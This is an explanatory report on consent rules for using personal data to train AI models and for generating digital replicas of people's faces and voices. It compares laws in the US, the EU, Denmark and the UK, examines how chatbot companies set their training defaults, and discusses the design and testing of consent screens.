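The United States has no general federal privacy law. About twenty states have passed their own, and most use an opt-out rule for ordinary data and an opt-in rule for sensitive data. A company may collect and use ordinary data without consent if it discloses its purposes. Residents may opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising and of some kinds of profiling.

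None of these opt-outs clearly covers a company that trains on its own users' data. If the illustrator lived in Virginia, she could stop her chatbot provider from selling her conversations to another developer, but the statute would not give her a general right to stop the provider from training its own model on them. The company would be offering the switch in her settings by choice. Public posts get even less protection, because the state laws generally exclude information that a person has made publicly available. This explains why Meta could offer an objection form to users in Belgium without offering one in Boston.

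Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut require companies to get consent before using sensitive data. California gives residents a right to limit how companies use it, and Utah and Iowa require only notice and a chance to opt out. Since July 2026, Connecticut has also required companies to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models. The disclosure may alert some users who would otherwise never have looked for an opt-out setting.

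Several states also require companies to obey a signal sent by the browser. Once a user turns on Global Privacy Control, every website she visits receives a request not to sell or share her data. California, Colorado and Connecticut treat this as a valid opt-out, and from January 2027 California will require browsers to include such a setting. The signal covers only sale and advertising, so it does not stop a chatbot company from training on users' data. In the EU, the governments' October position deleted the Commission's plan to make websites respect automatic browser signals about cookies.

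The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned in 2024 that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to allow AI training on data already collected could be unfair or deceptive. The warning concerns how a company makes the change, so a company that clearly notifies people may still choose an opt-out default.

The federal children's privacy rule is opt-in. A service must get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting data from a child under 13. The FTC tightened the rule in 2025, and companies had to comply with most of the changes by 22 April 2026. A service must now get separate consent before disclosing a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC said that disclosing data to train AI is not integral, so a parent can let a child use a spelling app and still refuse to let the app's owner pass recordings to an AI developer. The rule covers services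 aimed at children and those that know they have child users. It does little about photographs of a child that a parent posts publicly.

| Data and place | If nobody acts | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Adult's public posts, EU and UK | Training lawful if the company passes the three-part test | An objection, which the company may sometimes refuse |
| Sensitive data, EU and UK | Training unlawful unless an exception applies | Explicit consent |
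| Adult's public posts on Meta, Brazil | Training allowed since August 2024 | An objection form |
| Company's own ordinary user data, most US states | Training lawful if disclosed | A setting, if the company offers one |
| Sale of ordinary non-public data, US states with privacy laws | Sale lawful | An opt-out, sent by the browser in some states |
| Disclosure of an under-13's data for AI training, US | Disclosure unlawful | Separate consent from a parent |

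### Objecting after the model exists

If the illustrator objects before Meta's next training run, Meta can leave her posts out. If she objects afterwards, Article 21 still applies to the copies in Meta's dataset, and a successful objection normally entitles her to have them deleted. But a model already trained on her posts is as hard to correct as one trained on her drawings.

Lawyers first have to decide whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's regulator argued in 2024 that a language model does not store any. Later that year the EDPB took a stricter view, accepting a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Developers have to document their tests, and showing that a model resists one well-known attack does not prove that it would resist another.

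If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, so the illustrator has no right under the GDPR to object to it. This holds even if the developer trained the model unlawfully, although a regulator may still act against the training itself. If the model is not anonymous, the regulator can order the developer to delete some or all of the dataset, or the model itself. The order has to be proportionate, so one illustrator's late objection is unlikely to lead a regulator to order the deletion of a model that millions of people use.

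Regulators are more likely to order a developer to delete a model when the developer broke the law from the start. In the United States, the FTC made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, delete algorithms built from children's data it had collected without parental consent. European regulators could do the same to a developer that ignored thousands of timely objections. That risk gives developers a reason to process objections before training, but it does little for people who object afterward.

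Someone who consents and later withdraws faces the same technical problem, because the developer cannot remove her data from a model it has already trained. Under an opt-in rule, though, everyone in this position agreed at least once, whereas under opt-out the group includes everyone who missed the notice. Objectors who act late should count as wrongly included. Suppose that 580 of 1,000 users object to training and a fifth of them eventually send the form. The company would train on the data of 464 objectors if all the forms arrived in time, but 522 if half were late.

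### Personal data in the decision rule

The three-part test resembles the decision rule, but it does not depend on how many people would agree. The necessity requirement concerns what the developer loses without the data, which is part of G, the loss from one wrongful exclusion. The balancing test concerns L, the loss from one wrongful inclusion. Safeguards such as a waiting period increase a_out, the share of objectors who manage to opt out. Reasonable expectations differ from agreement, since a user who fully expects Meta to train on her posts may still want to refuse.

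The share of adults who would permit training on their public posts, p, is very uncertain. In a survey of German Meta users that noyb commissioned in 2025, only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI. That is probably an underestimate of p, because many people who don't actively want this would still permit it, and noyb was campaigning on the issue. DuckDuckGo's figures on chatbot training suggest that p is between 42% and 70%. Suppose that 10% of objectors use Meta's form in time and that 5% of willing users would find an opt-in setting.

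| Share who would permit training | Opt-in does better if L exceeds |
|---|---|
| 7% | 0.08G |
| 42% | 0.76G |
| 70% | 2.5G |

A court that gives weight to the posts being public, as the Cologne court did, is in effect treating L as small. If L is half of G, opt-out does better than opt-in at 42% and 70%, but not at 7%.

Those figures don't count harm to people other than the users. At 42%, the dataset would include 942 of 1,000 users under opt-out and 21 under opt-in. If including each user's posts also does harm e to the friends and relatives who appear in them, opt-in does better when 522L + 921e exceeds 399G. With L at half of G, that happens once e is above 0.15G. Facebook posts contain so much about other people that this harm may well determine which default is better, and Meta's filters for names and email addresses would reduce it only partly.

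The answer is clearer for sensitive data. If 20% of users would permit training on conversations about their health, a fifth of objectors would opt out under an opt-out default, and 2% of willing users would opt in under an opt-in default, then opt-in would do better whenever L exceeded 0.31G. L is probably well above G for such conversations, because someone could lose a job if a model repeats their diagnosis, while the developer can obtain medical text elsewhere. L is higher still for children, many of whom are too young to find or understand an opt-out.

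The practical case for an opt-out is much weaker when the company could have asked people to choose, though the legal case for legitimate interests may be equally good either way. A developer that scrapes the web can choose only between an opt-out and no data. Meta had an account for each of its users and was already interrupting them with a notice, so it could have asked. At p = 42%, asking would have been better than an opt-out if the burden of answering was less than about half of L.

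## Asking users for their conversations and files: the consent screen and the setting behind it

A chatbot company can ask its users even more easily than Meta can, because the illustrator reads its screens and types into its chatbot every day. It could ask whether it may train on her client emails, and she could answer in seconds. Most companies instead turn training on by default and put the setting to turn it off in a menu.

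### Consumer accounts and business accounts

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) concluded in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that all six American developers they studied train on consumers' conversations by default. They analysed 28 privacy policies, help pages and notices, using the versions from May 2025 and adding Anthropic's later change. The evidence is weakest for Amazon. Its policies do not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot, Nova, about keeping and reviewing conversations to improve AI models.

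| Developer | Trains on consumer chats by default | Clear way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not stated in its policies | Not stated | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes, since autumn 2025 | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Amazon, Google and OpenAI may train on files that users upload, while Microsoft may train on typed text but excludes the contents of uploaded files. An illustrator who pastes a contract into Microsoft's Copilot may therefore give away more than one who attaches it, although Microsoft says it removes names and addresses before training. The companies also differ on teenagers. In 2025 Microsoft did not train on data from users under 18, and Google did so only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 and described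 no separate treatment for teenagers.

The same companies usually reverse the default for business customers. OpenAI, for example, does not train on organisations' data unless they opt in. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system in which paying customers get privacy automatically, but the default depends more on whether the customer is an individual or an organisation than on whether they pay. GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, trains by default on the data of individuals who pay for its Copilot coding assistant, though heise online's *Only with opt-out* reports an exemption for students and teachers who get the Pro plan free. Google's help pages for its Gemini chatbot did not distinguish between free and paid plans in early November 2026, according to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026).

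Organisations have lawyers who read the terms, and they can take their business elsewhere. When they negotiate, the result is usually no training, which suggests that many consumers would get the same terms if they could bargain too. Companies can argue that businesses hold trade secrets and owe their clients confidentiality while most consumers do not, but some consumers, like the illustrator, owe confidentiality to clients whose emails they keep in a consumer account. Employers have noticed that confidential work can end up in personal accounts. Under Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*, staff may not use a personal Copilot plan on university code unless they have switched training off and obtained written approval.

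### How three companies changed their defaults

Anthropic announced on 28 August 2025 that it would train on the conversations and coding sessions of people with free, Pro and Max accounts unless they switched this off. Business, government and education customers were not affected. Existing users saw a pop-up about updated terms with a large "Accept" button and, beneath it, a smaller switch for training that was already on. They had until 8 October to respond, and after that they had to make a selection to continue. Although users had to respond, the preset switch let them agree to training without actively choosing it.

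Anthropic said the data would help it detect harmful content more accurately and improve its models' coding and reasoning. Wheeler noted that its policy also cited a legitimate interest in ensuring that AI has a positive impact on society. The Verge and TechCrunch criticised the pop-up because people could agree to training without noticing. The change ended the only opt-in default that King and colleagues had found among the six developers.

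On 25 March 2026, GitHub gave thirty days' notice that from 24 April it would train on the prompts, suggestions and code snippets of individual Copilot users unless they opted out. Until then it had said that it did not use data from any plan for training, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings*. The company's reason for the change, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, is that real use improves the models. In tests with data from Microsoft employees, programmers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions.

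GitHub says in its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that it does not train on private code stored on its servers, but that it may train on snippets Copilot handles while someone is working on that code. A programmer who reads only the first part could easily misjudge what she is sharing. GitHub did, considerately, keep anyone who had already refused to let it collect this data for product improvement out of training, so they did not have to object again.

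Google's change was the hardest to notice. In summer 2026 it replaced an old account setting with Search Services History, which covers Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News. Google told users by email that the new setting would copy their most recent choice. If the old setting was on, Google would also start saving the images, files, audio and video they used in searches, and it could use them to develop AI models. People who had let Google save their typed searches were therefore opted in by default to letting it train on their photos. Google's stated reason for saving the files was convenience, since people could then go back to an earlier photo search.

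Google required users who wanted to stay out of training to give up their saved history. *Google to stop blocking search history* (Smalley, 2026) reports that many people missed Google's email, whose subject line did not mention AI, and that a class-action law firm announced an investigation in August. On 30 November Google promised a separate control, which will arrive over the coming months and cover future activity, according to *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026). Google did not explain the reversal, and its announcement names only Search, Maps and Shopping, so it is unclear whether the control will apply to other services.

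Google had promised the same separation for Gemini two weeks earlier. Until then, a single setting, on by default for adults, had controlled both history and training. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* that both new settings are off by default, which would make Gemini opt-in. It's less clear what happens to people whose old setting was on, who are probably most of Gemini's users.

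None of the three companies appears to have published how many users switched training off, though each must know the number, because its software has to check the setting before it uses a conversation. Critics disagree about the remedy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, says in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that people should always be able to opt out. King and colleagues go further and want lawmakers to require opt-in.

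### How companies can get around an opt-in rule

An opt-in rule may achieve little if the company that asks for consent dislikes the rule, as American banks have shown. Since the summer of 2010, they have been barred from charging overdraft fees on cash-machine withdrawals or one-off card purchases unless the customer has agreed to the overdraft service. Banks earned a great deal from these fees, so they asked customers to agree by letter and phone, in branches and on their websites. In a 2011 survey by the Center for Responsible Lending, which campaigns against abusive lending, 60% of those who had agreed said an important reason was to avoid a fee for a declined card, though banks generally charged no such fee. Almost half said they had agreed partly to stop the messages.

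The law professor Lauren Willis used this case in *When Nudges Fail* (2013) to explain why some defaults are "slippery". Willis argues that a default won't hold when a company has a strong reason to oppose it and can reach the customer, and the customer finds the decision confusing and has no settled preference. Pension enrolment doesn't meet the most important condition, because employers seldom push staff to leave the plan. Training on chatbot conversations meets all four for many users. The company wants the data and designs the screen, few people know what training involves, and Zou's survey suggests that many don't feel strongly about it.

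The overdraft default partly worked. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported in 2013 that only about 16% of accounts at the large banks it studied were opted in. But people who overdrew often, the customers the rule was meant to protect, were much more likely to have opted in. Among new customers, the share ranged from below 10% at some banks to above 40% at others. The banks' customers differed, but all the banks followed the same rule, and the way each bank asked is the most likely reason for much of that range.

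Researchers can study the design of consent requests closely with cookie notices, because they can vary one feature at a time. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), by Christine Utz and colleagues, reports three experiments on a German shopping website with more than 80,000 visitors, which varied the notice's position, number of choices and wording. Visitors were most likely to respond to a notice at the lower left of the screen. They accepted tracking more often when they had a yes-or-no question than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Highlighting the "accept" button or ticking boxes in advance had a large effect. The researchers concluded that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would allow third-party cookies if every box started empty.

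In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 consent notices on popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal legal conditions, such as making refusal as easy as acceptance. They then showed eight common designs to 40 people. Moving the refuse button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, and putting detailed options on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Consent did not differ between banners and notices that blocked the whole page.

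Forty people is a small sample, and cookie notices often appear on pages that people may never visit again. People will probably read more carefully when a chatbot they use daily asks them a single question about the service, so design may matter less there. Still, a company that hides the option to refuse can expect more people to agree.

This complicates the decision rule for choosing a default. The rule assumed that nobody who objects ends up in the data under opt-in. If a share b of objectors press "yes" anyway, because they misread the screen or want it to go away, opt-in causes wrongful inclusions too. It then does better than opt-out only when

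(1 − p)(1 − a_out − b)L > p(1 − a_in)G

As b rises towards 1 − a_out, the share of objectors whom an opt-out rule would have missed, the left side falls to zero and opt-in loses its advantage. If a legislator requires opt-in but lets the company design the consent screen, that advantage depends on b being small.

### Designing the question

One of the strictest standards for such a screen comes from work on private messaging. In *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) recommend that AI features in apps such as Signal and WhatsApp stay off until the user turns them on. These apps use encryption that lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, and a user who does nothing keeps that protection.

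They also conclude that consent cannot make every use acceptable. If a company trains a shared model on encrypted messages, its answers to strangers will depend partly on those messages, which breaks the promise of encryption no matter who consented. Chatbot companies don't make that promise, since they have to read a request to answer it, but the advice about how to ask for consent still applies to them.

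The best time to ask is once the illustrator knows what she uses the service for. At sign-up she cannot know that she'll be pasting in clients' complaints by March. In a 2015 study by Rebecca Balebako and colleagues, people who saw a privacy notice while using a quiz app remembered it better than people who saw it in the app store. A chatbot could ask after, say, the fifth conversation and leave everything out of training until she answers.

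**Separate questions.** Google's summer setting used one switch for two decisions. Someone who left it on may have wanted to keep her old searches but not to help train a model, and Google could not tell from its records which she wanted. Knodel and colleagues recommend asking for consent to use an AI feature separately from consent to train on that use, without making either a condition of the other. Human review may need its own question too, because it worried the people in Zou's survey more than training did. Three questions are probably the limit, since each one makes people more impatient to finish.

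Connected services need particular care because a user who agrees to the connection may also be allowing a company to train on her data. If she links Gmail or Google Photos to Search, Google does not train directly on her inbox or photo library, but it does train on summaries, excerpts and inferences that Search produces from them. A summary of a two-line email will probably contain most of what the email said. Apple's assistant Siri can pass a request to ChatGPT, and Knodel and colleagues approve of this link being off until the user enables it. But if she has signed in to her ChatGPT account, OpenAI may train on the request by default, unless she has changed that account's setting.

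The "yes" and "no" buttons should be the same size and colour and on the same page, with neither selected in advance. The wording matters as much. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues describe as an attempt to make people feel guilty for refusing. A plainer version would read: "May we use your new conversations to train our AI models? Our staff may read some of them. You can change your answer later, but we cannot remove conversations from models we have already trained." The buttons would say "Yes, use them" and "No, don't use them".

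Reassuring wording can also confuse users. In November 2024, WhatsApp showed new users of its Meta AI chat a screen promising that personal messages stay private. Knodel and colleagues point out that many people would consider a message to Meta AI personal, but WhatsApp did not use encryption to keep those messages from Meta.

**Past conversations.** The illustrator wrote last year's messages under last year's terms, so her new consent should cover only what she writes afterwards, unless the company asks about the older messages separately. Anthropic limited its change to new and resumed chats. That is better than taking everything, but a user who reopens an old conversation to add one line may not realise that she has included the earlier messages too.

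A refusal should also cover conversations that the company has stored but not yet used. Google's setting did not work this way. According to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*, the company may keep using past history that a user has not deleted, even after she turns the setting off. To withdraw fully, she had to choose "Turn off and delete activity", which also erased her own record.

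King and colleagues found that Anthropic keeps conversations for thirty days if the user has opted out of training and for five years otherwise. If a company trained a new model every six months, a conversation kept for five years could be used to train ten of them. The consent screen should therefore show the storage period next to the question about training.

Refusing should not lead to longer storage either. Google kept chats for 72 hours when Gemini's old setting was off. Under the November change, it will keep them for about two months when history is off. Google may have good reasons, such as investigating abuse, but the change works against users who turn history off so that Google stores less.

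Google keeps the search data it selects for training for up to four years, disconnected from the user's account. Disconnecting the data protects the user if it leaks, but presumably also prevents Google from finding her conversations if she withdraws consent. Google should therefore wait before disconnecting them, perhaps for a month, to give her time to change her mind.

Knodel and colleagues want withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it, which European law also requires. They cite the eight steps Brazilians once needed to reach Meta's opt-out form as an example of what to avoid. If one tap turned training on, one tap from the same kind of screen should turn it off. The company also has to tell users that turning training off applies only from then on.

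Companies should state exceptions to a training setting next to the controls they affect. Even when a user has refused training, Anthropic may still use conversations that its safety systems flag or that the user reports through feedback. Google also makes an exception for feedback. Someone who has refused training and then presses the thumbs-down button may be sending in the whole conversation. A short notice beside that button would help them more than a paragraph in the privacy policy.

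**Renewal.** Knodel and colleagues recommend renewing consent periodically, because people forget what they agreed to and services change. Apple's AI features, for instance, were off by default when they first came out, and a software update a few months later switched them on. (Apple did not train on users' data in either version.) But as the banks' letters illustrate, if a company asks everyone again each month, people who refused will eventually say yes to be left alone. The company should therefore ask the people who said yes, perhaps once a year, and treat silence as a no. It should ask the others again only if the use changes substantially. This will miss some people who have since changed their minds, but they can turn the setting on themselves, and the company has an incentive to make it easy to find.

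### Testing a live screen

A company can follow all this advice and still produce a screen that misleads people, so it should test the screen on users. It shows its normal screen to one random group of new users and a neutral forced choice to another. The neutral version states the facts in a few sentences and offers two equal buttons in random order, so that people who always press the left one don't skew the result. A day later, the company asks both groups whether training is on for their account, whether staff may read their conversations, and whether switching training off removes conversations from existing models.

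Suppose that 2,000 people see each version. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented results | Live screen | Neutral question |
|---|---|---|
| Said yes to training | 74% | 46% |
| Of those, knew a day later that training was on | 55% | 90% |
| Said yes and knew it | 41% | 41% |

The live screen raised acceptance by 28 percentage points. With groups of this size, chance could account for about three points, so the difference is real. The last row shows that the two screens produced the same share of people who agreed and knew they had, so the additional acceptances seem to have come mostly from people who did not realise what they had accepted.

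The results also give a lower bound for b. If 46% of users would truly agree, then 54 of every 100 object, and at least 28 of those 54 pressed "yes" on the live screen, so b is at least 0.52. Among 1,000 users, that is at least 280 wrongful inclusions, compared with 486 under an opt-out switch in a menu if 10% of objectors used it. The live screen is opt-in by any definition, but it fails to protect more than half of objectors.

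No regulator has set a limit for this gap. Ten points would be a reasonable warning sign, because it is well beyond what chance would produce at this sample size and less than half the effect Nouwens and colleagues found when they moved the refuse button. A company with a larger gap would have to explain it or change the screen.

A high acceptance rate does not by itself prove manipulation. A screen might persuade more people to accept by explaining clearly that the company deletes names first, but then more people would also answer the comprehension questions correctly. If acceptance rises and comprehension falls, the screen is probably getting people to accept by confusing them.

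The neutral version also needs checking, because a sentence about staff reading conversations will lower acceptance and one about better answers will raise it. Someone outside the product team should write at least two neutral versions for the company to test. If their acceptance rates differ by six points, the company cannot draw a conclusion from a six-point gap on its live screen.

The test can also show that a screen puts off willing people. If 46% accept the neutral question and 20% accept the live one, the live screen is causing wrongful exclusions, perhaps because its warning sounds alarming or its "yes" button is hard to find. Companies will find that result without being asked, but they have much less reason to look for the opposite one. A regulator should therefore require them to run the test before launch, keep the screenshots, and report both acceptance rates along with the answers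 to the three questions.

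## Faces and likenesses: permission before a replica is generated

A chatbot user who answers a consent screen is deciding about her own conversations, but the user of an image generator is often not the person whose consent matters. A stranger can take a still from one of the illustrator's YouTube videos, upload it to a generator and ask for a clip of her recommending a brand of pens. The stranger has accepted the company's terms, but the illustrator has not agreed to the use of her face and may never find out that the clip exists.

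A digital replica is a realistic computer-generated version of an identifiable person's face, body or voice. For more than a century, American law has required permission to use a person's face in advertising, and since 2024 legislators have been extending that rule to replicas. Most of the new laws cover publishing a replica, and very few cover generating one. Some only give the person depicted a way to have the replica taken down.

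### The right of publicity

In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose portrait a flour company had printed on about 25,000 advertising posters without asking her. The decision caused an outcry, and the next year the state legislature made it unlawful to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without first getting that person's written consent. An advertiser who gets no reply therefore may not use the picture.

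Lawyers now call this the right of publicity, a person's right to control commercial use of their name, image or voice. The name comes from a 1953 case over baseball cards, in which a federal appeals court held that a player could sell the exclusive right to use his picture. Federal law has no general right of publicity, but most states recognise one through statutes, court decisions or both.

In most states everyone holds the right of publicity, though Ohio protects only people whose identity has commercial value. An ordinary person's name and face can have commercial value too. In 2011 Facebook began showing users' names and profile pictures in adverts for brands they had "liked". Users sued under California's statute, and Facebook argued that they had agreed to this in its terms of service. The company settled in 2013 for $20 million, and each person who claimed received about $15.

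Commercial use usually means advertising and merchandise. News reports, novels and films about a person generally fall outside the right, even when they are sold for profit. The illustrator could probably sue over the pen advert in most states, but a stranger who made a humiliating clip of her and sold nothing might not be liable. Much of the new legislation tries to close that gap.

States differ most on whether the right to control the use of one's likeness survives death, and for how long. Wisconsin's statutory right protects only the living. The right lasts 40 years after death in New York, 70 in California and 100 in Indiana. In Tennessee it lasts ten years and then continues for as long as someone keeps using the likeness commercially. Longer terms make it harder to find the heirs and ask their permission.

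Requiring permission first is easier to defend for faces than for web pages, because an advertiser who wants to use a particular person's face already knows whom to ask.

### Image rights in Europe

Under a German rule from 1907, nobody may distribute or publicly display a picture of a person without that person's consent, whether or not they make money from it. The rule was adopted a few years after two photographers slipped into Otto von Bismarck's house and photographed his corpse. It has exceptions for people involved in events of public interest, crowds, and passers-by who appear only incidentally in a picture of a place. The protection lasts until ten years after the person's death. French courts developed a similar right from the Civil Code's protection of private life.

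Britain has no image right. Rihanna won her 2013 case against Topshop, which had sold a T-shirt with her photograph on it, only because buyers were likely to think she had approved it. The illustrator has no fans who would think that, so the same argument would help her little.

European personality rights have traditionally been non-transferable, mainly defensive and only partly commercial, as Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) explains. An American performer can treat her likeness more like property and sell exclusive rights to it. This gives her more ways to earn money, but she can also lose control of her face by signing a single contract.

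### Permission before publication, or removal afterwards

A duty to remove a replica on request works like an opt-out, because the replica stays online until the person depicted finds it and objects. A duty to obtain permission first is an opt-in, though the person may still have to sue to enforce it. Several of the new laws impose both duties.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, makes people liable if they publish someone's voice or likeness knowing that person has not authorised it. It also covers tools whose primary purpose is to produce unauthorised likenesses, so it addresses generation as well as publication. This provision probably does not apply to general image generators, which people use mainly for other things.

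California and New York regulate contracts for replicas of living people and also restrict replicas of the dead. Since January 2025, California has required anyone who puts a replica of a dead celebrity in a film or recording to get consent from whoever holds the rights. Those who don't can owe at least $10,000. New York at first let producers use a dead performer's replica if they added a disclaimer, but in December 2025 it began to require consent from heirs or executors.

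The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers only intimate images, including AI-generated ones. It makes publishing them without consent a crime, which is a permission-first rule. Platforms must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid notice, as the European Commission's IP Helpdesk explains in *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). That duty, which has applied since May 2026, helps victims who cannot identify who posted an image, but they have to discover it first, and 48 hours is long enough for other people to save it.

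The NO FAKES bill would go much further. It would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Platforms would have to remove replicas that the person had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

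Denmark has proposed the broadest European rule. Its consultation draft, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret*, would forbid making a realistic digital imitation of a person available to the public without their consent. Performers would get a separate right over imitations of their performances. *Copyright extension* (Teilmann-Lock, 2025) translates this provision. Both protections would last until 50 years after death. People could report imitations of themselves under the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets procedures for removing illegal content.

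The start date for Denmark's law has moved from March to July 2026 and then to the new year. Hutiri and colleagues wrote in April that Denmark had already changed its law, but the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, did not introduce the bill until 8 October, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

Even if parliament adopts it, the Danish rule will have limits. Someone who generates a replica but shows it to nobody will not break the rule. The injured person would have to bring a civil case herself, because the Copyright Act's criminal penalties would not apply, as the law firm Lindahl explains in *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*. Platforms would have to block an imitation only in Denmark, so people elsewhere could still watch it, according to Karttunen (2026) in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*.

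Critics also question the choice of copyright law. The copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz called the proposal the right idea in the wrong legal framework. A member of the Danish parliament's culture committee argued in a question that copyright exists to help people share and license works, while this proposal aims to stop them sharing (Kulturudvalget, 2025). Karttunen notes that the Danish authorities do not regard the new protection as copyright. Whether the protection is called copyright matters less to the illustrator than whether platforms act on her report, and a clear statutory right should make the report easier to write. Some experts would rather improve enforcement of existing laws, and Karttunen lists several that Denmark could use against deepfakes, including rules on identity theft and on using people's pictures in marketing.

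France's approach is narrower. According to the IP Helpdesk, the French Criminal Code covers circulating a replica without consent when it is neither obviously artificial nor identified as such. A clear label can therefore replace permission, except for sexual deepfakes, which are a separate offence.

Few laws apply when a replica is generated, and those that do mostly concern sexual images. Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The government brought the offence into force weeks after users of the social network X prompted its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised pictures of women from ordinary photographs. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted for an EU-wide ban on AI for sexualised deepfakes (Kammer, 2026, *EU-Parlament beschließt Verbot von KI für sexualisierte Deepfakes*).

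For other replicas, Britain is still at the planning stage. The government had scheduled a consultation for summer 2026. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage wrote to the minister for creative industries to ask when it would start.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | When permission is needed | Removal on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of publicity, most US states | In force | Before commercial use | Through a court |
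| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force | Before publication | Through a court |
| California, replicas of the dead | In force | Before use in a film or recording | Through a court |
| New York, replicas of the dead | In force | Before use | Through a court |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, intimate images | In force | Before publication | Within 48 hours |
| NO FAKES bill | Passed by a Senate committee | Before publication | Yes |
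| Denmark's amendment | Bill introduced in October | Before publication | Yes, under EU platform rules |
| England and Wales, intimate images | In force | Before generation | Separate online safety rules |
| UK, other replicas | Consultation not begun by mid-October | No specific rule | No specific rule |

### Sora 2: two defaults in one product

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, with an app for making and sharing short AI videos. The company used an opt-in rule for real people and an opt-out rule for copyrighted characters.

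To let the app use her face, a user recorded a short video of her head and voice, which OpenAI used to verify her identity. She then chose who could put her in videos: only herself, people she approved, mutual followers or everyone. She could see every video that included her, even unpublished drafts, and could delete them or withdraw her permission. The app was supposed to refuse requests for living public figures who had not opted in this way.

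Studios had to object if they did not want their characters to appear. Within hours, users were posting videos of SpongeBob and Pikachu. The Motion Picture Association said that OpenAI, not rightsholders, was responsible for preventing infringement. On 3 October, three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rightsholders more control over characters, similar to the opt-in model for faces.

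There was a reason to treat characters and faces differently. A film studio has lawyers who can find its characters and write to OpenAI, while the illustrator has no one to watch for her face. Studios therefore have a much higher a_out, the share of objectors who manage to opt out. But hardly any studio had completed an opt-out on launch day. Very few would have agreed to free, unlimited use, so OpenAI gained little accuracy by not asking.

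The opt-in rule for faces also had gaps. Dead people could not record themselves to opt in, and OpenAI let users depict historical figures. Users made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and in mid-October OpenAI stopped them at the request of King's estate. It also let representatives of recently deceased public figures ask to opt them out.

The rule sometimes failed for the living as well. The app generated the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had never recorded himself for it. OpenAI strengthened its filters and expressed regret in a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies. The security company Reality Defender reported that it had got past the identity check within a day of launch by using footage of other people. An opt-in rule for faces depends on software that recognises whom a request is about. When that software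 fails, people are included without their permission, as they would be under an opt-out.

In December 2025 Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to license more than 200 characters for Sora, but not actors' faces or voices. The plan fell through because OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora. In July 2026 Meta withdrew its Instagram opt-out for faces after three days. Both episodes show that an opt-out for other people's faces or characters can be hard to defend even where no statute clearly forbids it. They don't show how many people would have agreed, since a loud minority can force a company to retreat.

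### Consent in a contract

Actors have negotiated the most detailed rules on consent to replicas. Control over replicas was one of the main issues in SAG-AFTRA's 2023 strike, and the film and television contract that ended it treats two kinds of replica differently.

If a studio scans an actor during a job, it must give her 48 hours' notice and get her consent before using the replica. The consent must include a reasonably specific description of the intended use, and she must either sign it separately from her employment contract or initial the clause in the contract. The studio then pays her for the days she would have worked if she had performed the scenes herself. To use the replica in another film, the studio must get her consent again and negotiate new pay.

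A studio also needs an actor's consent to build a replica from existing footage without her taking part. It has to agree a price with her, but the film contract sets no minimum. The union's 2025 video game agreement lets actors suspend consent during a strike, which stops companies from using their replicas to make new material. The film contract left open whether studios may train AI systems on performances.

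People without a union often get a release form instead. A typical one lets a producer use a person's image for any purpose, in all media now known or later invented, throughout the universe and forever. If the illustrator signs such a form to present a filmed drawing course, the producer could argue that she agreed to a replica that teaches a second course in her place, even though nobody mentioned replicas when she signed.

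The opt-in rule still formally applies, but it protects few of the extras who object. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 extras would refuse unlimited reuse of their scans if they could do so without consequences, and that 80% of those 900 sign anyway because the form comes with the job. Opt-in then wrongly includes 720 people, while an opt-out used by 5% of objectors would wrongly include 855. In the decision rule, b, the share of objectors who say yes anyway, is 0.8 here, and opt-in loses most of its advantage.

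Since January 2025, California and New York have tried to limit contracts that allow digital replicas. A clause allowing a replica is unenforceable if three conditions all hold: the replica would replace work the person would otherwise have done herself, the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and neither a lawyer nor a union negotiated for her. An actor whose lawyer approves a vague clause is therefore bound by it. The laws also do not cover the terms of service that people accept when they post photographs.

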